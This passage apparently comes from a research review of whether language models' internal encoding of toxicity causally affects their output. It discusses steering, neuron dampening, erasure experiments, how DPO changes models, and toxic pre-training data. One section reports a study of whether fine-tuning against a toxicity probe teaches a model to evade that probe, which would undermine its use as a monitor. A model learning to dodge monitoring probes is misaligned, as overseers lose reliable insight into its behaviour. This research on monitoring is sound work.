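One kind of steering shifts the model's hidden states along a direction so that the average toxic state equals the average non-toxic one. Applying it to the last hidden state at every step of generation reduced toxicity. But the model chooses its next word from that state, so the result shows that the direction can control the output. It doesn't show that the model normally uses information about the prompt's toxicity. *MidSteer* (2026) also notes that most steering methods offer few guarantees about side effects.

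Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, acted directly on what distinguishes toxic text. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences through each model and recorded the highest activation of every neuron outside the attention parts. For each neuron, they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random toxic sentence activates it more strongly than a random non-toxic one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They then multiplied the neuron's activation by

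$$\alpha = 1 - 2\,(\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

if its AUROC was above 0.5, and left it unchanged otherwise. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its activation, while a perfect detector keeps none.

Toxicity fell in every model tested. The table gives results for five of them, measured on RealToxicityPrompts with an open classifier instead of Perspective. The toxicity measure is not EMT, so its values are not comparable with those of the main study.

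| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 9.52 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.32 |
| Llama-2 | 0.379 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.96 |

Perplexity rose noticeably in Llama-2 but only moderately in most other models, and average scores on common-sense tests changed little. General damage to the models is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in toxicity.

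A control on MPT-7B supports this. Dampening randomly chosen neurons by a constant factor made perplexity worse but hardly changed toxicity. Suau and colleagues also switched neurons off completely in the same model. When they did this to more than about 2,000 of the best toxicity detectors, perplexity rose and toxicity began to rise too. So too strong an intervention can make the output more toxic, even when it targets neurons chosen for their link to toxicity. Skipping a whole layer could have a similar effect.

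These results are better evidence than the layer-skipping test that something related to toxicity information affects the output. But if information about input toxicity helped pre-trained models avoid toxic text, weakening the neurons that respond to it should have increased toxicity rather than reduced it.

The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because a neuron that responds to an insult may also make further insults more likely. Dampening it removes both effects. Many other neurons may still encode toxicity, so a probe might detect it almost as well as before. The dampening also affects every neuron with an AUROC even slightly above 0.5, which may be a large part of the network. The random control used a different, constant form of dampening, so it does not fully match the method in the table.

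### A more decisive experiment

Researchers could test the causal claim by combining precise erasure with the checks that the layer-skipping experiment lacked. For one model, one layer and one toxicity attribute, the experiment would go as follows:

1. Fit a LEACE edit on some of the prompts and use the others for testing. Probes in the main study read averages over tokens, but attention works on individual tokens. Labelling every token with its prompt's score, and giving each prompt the same total weight, makes a single edit work for both.
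2. Apply the edit while the model runs, and train new probes at that layer and all later ones. If the information comes back, erase it at the later layers too, one after another.
3. Check that perplexity on ordinary text hardly changes and that probes can still read other properties, such as topic and length.
4. Repeat the experiment with random edits of the same size.
5. Measure EMT and TC for the original model, the erased model and the randomly edited ones, using the same prompts and a classifier whose version doesn't change.

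Elazar and colleagues and the LEACE paper used random edits that removed the same number of directions as the real edits. But a single random direction in a space of 4,000 dimensions usually carries very little of the variation, so removing it barely changes the hidden states. A fair control for toxicity should change them by the same average distance as erasing toxicity does. Erasing an unrelated property that a probe can read equally well would be a useful second control.

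An edit that erases toxicity will probably also remove some information about swearing, which makes its effect harder to interpret. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a method that erases one property while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and another label. Researchers could erase toxicity while preserving information about whether the prompt contains a swear word, and then do the reverse. If the output changed only when they erased the information about swearing, the model would be using the swear words and not the toxicity itself.

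The possible results would have fairly clear interpretations:

| Result of erasing toxicity | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| EMT rises clearly more than after random edits | The model uses the information to avoid toxic output |
| EMT and TC fall clearly more than after random edits | The model uses the information to match the tone of its prompts |
| EMT changes as much after random edits | The change reflects general damage |
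| EMT stays the same and probes fail at all later layers | The model does not need this information in linear form |
| EMT stays the same but later probes succeed | The erasure was incomplete, so the test is inconclusive |

Researchers should repeat the test on all twelve models in the main study. If only the instruction-tuned models use the information to avoid toxic text, as suggested earlier, EMT should rise in those models and fall in the pre-trained ones. Researchers should also erase each attribute separately and measure all six each time. If erasing Threat changed threats but not profanity, general damage would be a much less likely explanation.

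This would take less work than it sounds. Suau and colleagues used 5,000 prompts, which keeps the standard error of EMT to about 0.007 at most. Using the same prompts before and after the edit should make the comparison even more precise.

Erasure would show whether a model uses the information at all, but the correlation across models concerns how strongly they encode it. Researchers could vary that strength within one model by adding noise. For each continuation, they would draw one random number and add that multiple of $c$ to the hidden state of every token the model writes. Drawing a separate number for each token would work less well, because the noise would largely average out. Shrinking the toxicity component would not reliably work either, because a newly trained probe could scale it back up.

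If the noise has $\sigma^2$ times the variance of the probe's estimates, we calculate that information strength falls from $s$ to

$$s' = \frac{s}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}$$

even after retraining a least-squares probe. Lowering Forward strength from 0.73 to 0.63 would take a $\sigma^2$ of about 0.34. If EMT rose steadily as researchers increased the noise, but did not rise under equally strong noise in other directions, this would be direct evidence that weaker encoding makes that model more toxic. Noise can only weaken an encoding, however, so finding out whether a stronger one would make a model less toxic probably requires changing how the model is trained.

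## What changes in training show

The correlation across models suggests that encoding the toxicity of input more strongly makes a model's output less toxic. If so, training that makes a model less toxic should usually strengthen the encoding, and training that weakens the encoding should tend to make the output more toxic. Instruction tuning fits this expectation, but several other kinds of training do not.

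### Detoxified models that encode less

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. To reduce toxicity, developers pair a harmless continuation $y^+$ with a toxic one $y^-$. For each pair, training minimizes

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

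Here $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities under the model in training and the original model, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to the original. The two models start out identical, so the loss starts at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If the harmless continuation becomes twice as likely and the toxic one half as likely, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to about 0.626. Because the loss depends only on the probabilities of text, training can lower it while either strengthening or weakening the encoding of toxicity.

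Waldis and colleagues compared Llama-2, Llama-3 and the multilingual model Aya-23 with versions that Li, Yong and Bach had detoxified using DPO. All three detoxified models were less toxic. Information strength also fell in every layer and in all four scenarios, and it fell most in the upper layers.

For Output and Backward, the fall agrees with the correlation across models, and range restriction could explain part of it. The fall in Input has no such explanation. DPO weakened the encoding of input toxicity and the models became less toxic, the opposite of what we would expect from the correlation of −0.89. In the main comparison, which also includes Llama-2 and Llama-3, instruction tuning lowered toxicity too, but it strengthened the encoding of input toxicity on average.

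Probes that predicted the number of words in the prompt also did worse after DPO, so the loss was not specific to toxicity. Waldis and colleagues conclude that DPO affects a model's internal representations well beyond its target. However, DPO may have only changed the scale of the hidden states. Probes trained with the same fixed learning rate could then do worse on every property, even though the information was still there. Rescaling the hidden states to equal variance before training the probes would be an easy way to check this.

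The case study cannot rule out the causal claim, because DPO could have lowered toxicity in some other way, with the weaker encoding making it only slightly less effective. But then the encoding matters less than whatever else DPO changed, and a developer could not use information strength to judge whether detoxification had worked.

### How GPT-2 changed under DPO

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* examined what DPO changes inside a model, using GPT-2 medium. It relies on the fact that an MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

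$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \mathrm{act}(k_i \cdot x)$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly the hidden state $x$ activates neuron $i$. The neuron adds its value vector $v_i$, scaled by its activation $m_i$, to the residual stream. Both $k_i$ and $v_i$ are weights, so they are the same for every prompt.

The researchers trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, using last-layer hidden states averaged over each comment's tokens. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors whose directions were closest to the probe's. These vectors promoted different kinds of toxic words. For example, one promoted obscenities, and another promoted words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

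To test whether these vectors affect the output, the researchers subtracted one vector at a time from the last hidden state while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts chosen because they tend to elicit very toxic text. They scaled each vector so that perplexity rose about as much as it did under DPO.

| Change to GPT-2 | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
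| Subtract one toxic value vector from layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Train with DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting a vector that promotes swear words lowers those words' scores directly, so the effect is less surprising than it looks. The same is true of other steering at the last layer.

For DPO, the researchers generated 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The harmless ones were GPT-2's ordinary output. They generated the toxic ones with a method that pushes the activations towards a classifier's target, using their own toxicity probe as the classifier. This made DPO more likely to move the model along the probe's direction, so the result might be weaker with toxic text from another source.

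DPO halved toxicity but hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Those vectors were still in the model, but the hidden states activated them less. According to the paper, many tiny changes in earlier layers add up to an offset that moves the hidden state away from the toxic keys.

For example, suppose a toxic neuron has the key $(1, -1)$. A hidden state of $(2, 1)$ gives a dot product of 1, which GPT-2's activation function turns into 0.84. If earlier layers shift the state to $(1.6, 1.5)$, the dot product falls to 0.1 and the activation to 0.05. The neuron's weights are unchanged, but it now adds almost nothing. Multiplying its key by ten brings the activation back to 0.84.

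The researchers also multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons in the detoxified GPT-2 by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, with no increase in perplexity. So DPO had left the model able to write toxic text. The experiment is weaker evidence that DPO works by reducing the activation of these neurons, because amplifying them would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too, and the paper reports no such control.

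These results do not show whether GPT-2 encoded toxicity more or less strongly after DPO, since the researchers did not train new probes on the detoxified model. If DPO had only added the same offset to every hidden state, a new linear probe would do just as well as before, because its constant $b$ would cancel the offset. The drop in probe performance that Waldis and colleagues measured in Llama and Aya must therefore involve more than a constant offset, unless it comes from the way they trained the probes.

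### Toxic neurons explain little of the effect

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, and measured how much of DPO's effect passes through the toxic neurons. The researchers used activation patching, in which they set selected neurons in the model before DPO to their average activations after DPO. They then measured the toxicity of the output with the open classifier Detoxify. They first patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction, then a much larger set in four groups.

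| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% | 0.138 |

Even in GPT-2, the toxic neurons account for only about a quarter of the reduction. The rest comes from small changes in activation across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons add less to the probe's direction, but the others add more, which offsets much of the decrease.

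The four groups together contain every neuron that adds less to the probe's direction after DPO, about 240,000 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. They differ in whether the value vector points with or against the probe and in whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. The paper reports that activations fall in neurons that point towards toxicity and rise in those that point away from it. This follows from how the neurons were selected, because if a neuron's value vector barely changes, it can add less to the probe's direction only by becoming less active when it points towards toxicity, or more active when it points away. In the three larger models, each group also holds 20% to 30% of the neurons, close to the 25% expected if both signs were random. I therefore read the groups as a way of sorting neurons, not as four separate mechanisms.

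Patching the four groups reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more, while patching the neurons that had moved the other way increased it. These results do not follow from the definition in the same way, so they show that movement along the probe's direction affects how toxic the text is. In a further test without training, the researchers lowered or raised the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, depending on which way each neuron pointed. Toxicity fell at least as much as under DPO in all four models, though the continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared fewer words with the originals.

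The later paper supports the earlier finding that DPO leaves the toxic weights in place, since the value vectors before and after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. But it corrects the earlier explanation of how DPO works, because reducing the activation of those vectors accounts for only a small part of the effect.

Both papers concern how much toxicity the hidden states express on average, which differs from information strength. Suppose a probe's toxicity estimates for two prompts are 0.2 and 0.8 before DPO, and 0.0 and 0.6 afterwards. The average has fallen by 0.2, but the estimates separate the prompts as well as before. DPO can lower the average along a toxicity direction while information strength rises, falls or stays the same.

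### Adding toxic text to the training data

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* changed the encoding at an earlier stage. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch. Each version's training data contained the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text. To this they added text from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the data in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

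The researchers expected that training on more toxic data would make toxicity's direction overlap less with those of other features. A model has to fit more features into its hidden states than there are dimensions, so the directions overlap, and rare features may overlap most. The researchers measured a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. In a toy transformer with 12 features and 4 dimensions, the entanglement of rare features fell sharply as the researchers added data containing them. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on more toxic text should be easier to steer away from toxicity, because the steering would disturb fewer other features.

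In Olmo-1B, they measured probe accuracy instead of entanglement. They trained a probe on every attention head (one of the parallel units in the attention part of a layer) to classify 8,960 texts that people had rated for toxicity. With 25% 4chan text in the training data, average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher than with none (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads reached especially high accuracy. The improvement is small, and because all heads in a model share one training run, the interval gives little indication of how much the result would vary if the models were trained again.

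The effect on the output was much larger. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, using 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective scores multiplied by 100. Loss is the prediction error on ordinary web text, so a higher value means a worse language model.

| Treatment after pre-training | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% toxic data |
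|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without further treatment, the model trained on toxic text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After each treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model. The difference was largest for DPO, which barely reduced the clean model's toxicity but cut the other model's by 72%.

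The advantage under steering depends partly on steering strength. At the same nominal strength, the model trained on toxic data loses more general ability than the clean model. With medium steering, it has a toxicity of 14.28 and a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 13.33 and 2.88 with strong steering, so the advantage disappears on these prompts when the losses are similar. It remains on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, where the same settings give toxicity of 8.19 for the model trained on toxic data and 19.82 for the clean model. With DPO, the two models' losses are nearly equal, so a greater loss of ability does not explain the advantage.

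After DPO, toxicity fell from 29.67 with no 4chan text to 19.85 with 5% and 13.02 with 10%, then rose to 13.19 with 15% and 15.97 with 20%. Steering also worked best at about 10%. But when the researchers asked the models directly whether a text was toxic, the answers kept improving as the share of toxic data rose. If detoxification worked only because the models recognized toxicity better, it should have kept improving too. The probe comparison covers only 0% and 25%, so it can't show whether the encoding was clearest near 10%.

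The same change in pre-training therefore goes with more toxic output before detoxification and less toxic output after it. A plausible explanation is that a clearer encoding of toxicity makes it easier for later training to either increase or reduce toxic output. However, the 4chan text also taught the models how to write abuse, and each addition made the training set larger. Either could affect how a model responds to DPO, regardless of the encoding. DPO also learns from contrasts between answers, and a model that produces more toxic text may have more for DPO to remove.

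### Training against a probe

A more direct way to train on the encoding is to judge the model's outputs with a probe. Researchers worry that the model would then learn to evade the probe instead of becoming less toxic, which would also make the probe useless for monitoring. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* tested this on the pre-trained Gemma-3-1B, which replied to toxic comments from a news discussion site.

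In the DPO experiments, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. A probe on layer 20 scored each reply's hidden states for toxicity. For each comment, the lowest-scoring reply became the preferred one and the highest-scoring reply became the rejected one. For comparison, the researchers also built pairs with an ordinary classifier that scored only the text. In separate experiments, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss as a penalty.

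They then tested held-out probes, which were made before the training but not used in it, and retrained probes, which were trained on the new model's hidden states. The table gives the AUROC for both.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
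| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with one probe as penalty | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning with ten probes as penalty | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. All three versions of DPO reduced toxicity, and the probes remained accurate when probes had chosen the preference pairs. Fine-tuning on toxic comments made the model more toxic, and a probe-based penalty prevented little of the increase. The probes used for the penalty became somewhat less accurate, with AUROC falling from 0.974 to 0.942 for the single probe, but retrained probes did not lose accuracy. So the model may have moved slightly away from the penalized direction while toxicity remained just as easy to detect along another. Probes can detect toxicity along quite different directions,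 since ten probes trained on different samples had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25.

These results come from one training run per condition and 100 test comments. By our calculation, the fall from 23% to 14% is about 1.7 standard errors, treating the two sets of replies as independent, and the differences between the three versions of DPO could easily be due to chance. The AUROC values are probably uncertain too. If the researchers tested the retrained probes on a similar number of replies, about 11 would have been toxic in the classifier condition, and the AUROC of 0.770 would have a standard error of about 0.09. The few toxic replies left after training may also be borderline cases that are harder to detect.

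The paper suggests that DPO with a probe preserves the encoding because the model has to use the features the probe reads to distinguish preferred from rejected replies. I find this doubtful. The probe scored the replies before training began, and DPO itself used only their text, so no part of the loss rewarded the model for keeping those features. The two kinds of DPO differed only in which replies were in the pairs. Drawing conclusions from the difference in results would require comparing those replies and doing a few more training runs.

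### Equal behaviour with different internal states

Models that behave alike can also differ in what they encode. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the chat model Qwen1.5 to refuse harmful requests. They gave every copy the same safety training, but first trained some copies to comply with 1,000 harmful requests. Both groups ended up refusing almost everything on a standard test.

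To compare the copies, Yang and colleagues translated each hidden state into the 20 vocabulary items it most resembled. An automated judge counted how many of these items named a harmful goal or a means to it. Copies previously trained on harmful examples had slightly higher counts than the others, by at most 0.106 items out of 20 on average at any model size. They also started complying with harmful requests sooner when both groups were then trained on harmful examples.

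The study concerns dangerous requests rather than toxicity scores, and the difference in counts is small. The researchers recorded the hidden states while each model wrote its own reply, so a refusal that names the danger ("I can't help with phishing") could raise the count. The earlier harmful training could also have caused both the higher counts and the faster relapse, without one causing the other. But if the difference holds up, two models can behave alike on a test and still differ in what they encode.

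### Comparing the directions of change

The table collects the training changes that concern toxicity. "Encoding" covers several measures, because the studies used different ones.

| Training | Change in encoding | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, six model pairs | Input toxicity up, output toxicity down | Down |
| DPO on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Aya-23 | Down in all four scenarios | Down |
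| DPO on GPT-2 | Not measured with new probes; toxic weights remain but are less active | Down |
| Toxic pre-training data, no detoxification | Slightly up | Up |
| Toxic pre-training data followed by DPO | Slightly up before DPO, not measured after it | Down, compared with clean data and DPO |
| DPO on Gemma-3-1B, pairs chosen by classifier | Probably down | Down |
| DPO on Gemma-3-1B, pairs chosen by probes | Still strong | Probably down |
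| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments | Still strong | Up |

Stronger encoding does not consistently go with either less or more toxic text, since the two columns show neither opposite directions in every row nor the same direction in every row. Some of the disagreement could come from comparing different measures, but not the contrast between instruction tuning and DPO in the main study, where Waldis and colleagues used the same kind of probe and the same four scenarios. Knowing that training strengthened a model's encoding of input toxicity is therefore not enough to predict whether its output became more or less toxic.

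This does not mean that the encoding has no effect, or that its effect varies. A change in toxicity $\Delta T$ combines the effect of the change in encoding $\Delta s$ with everything else the training did:

$$\Delta T = \beta\, \Delta s + u$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of encoding on toxicity and $u$ is the effect of all other changes. Suppose instruction tuning raises information strength by 0.10 and lowers EMT by 0.29, while DPO lowers information strength by 0.10 and EMT by 0.25. If $\beta$ is −0.5, the other changes contributed −0.24 and −0.30. If $\beta$ is +0.5, they contributed −0.34 and −0.20. Both values of $\beta$ fit these invented figures exactly, because each kind of training adds one equation and one new unknown, its own $u$. More rows in the table would not help unless researchers could measure $u$ or keep it constant.

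They could try to keep it constant by training a model to make input toxicity easier to read while penalizing any change in its predictions on harmless text. A second model could receive the same training for an unrelated property, such as prompt length. If only the first model's output became less toxic, that would be better evidence than any of the experiments above. But the training could also succeed by storing the toxicity score in a direction that no later layer uses, like the unused units in the small adding network. Information strength would then rise without changing the output, even in a model that depends on toxicity information stored elsewhere. Researchers would therefore have to combine the training with erasure to check that the model uses the added information.
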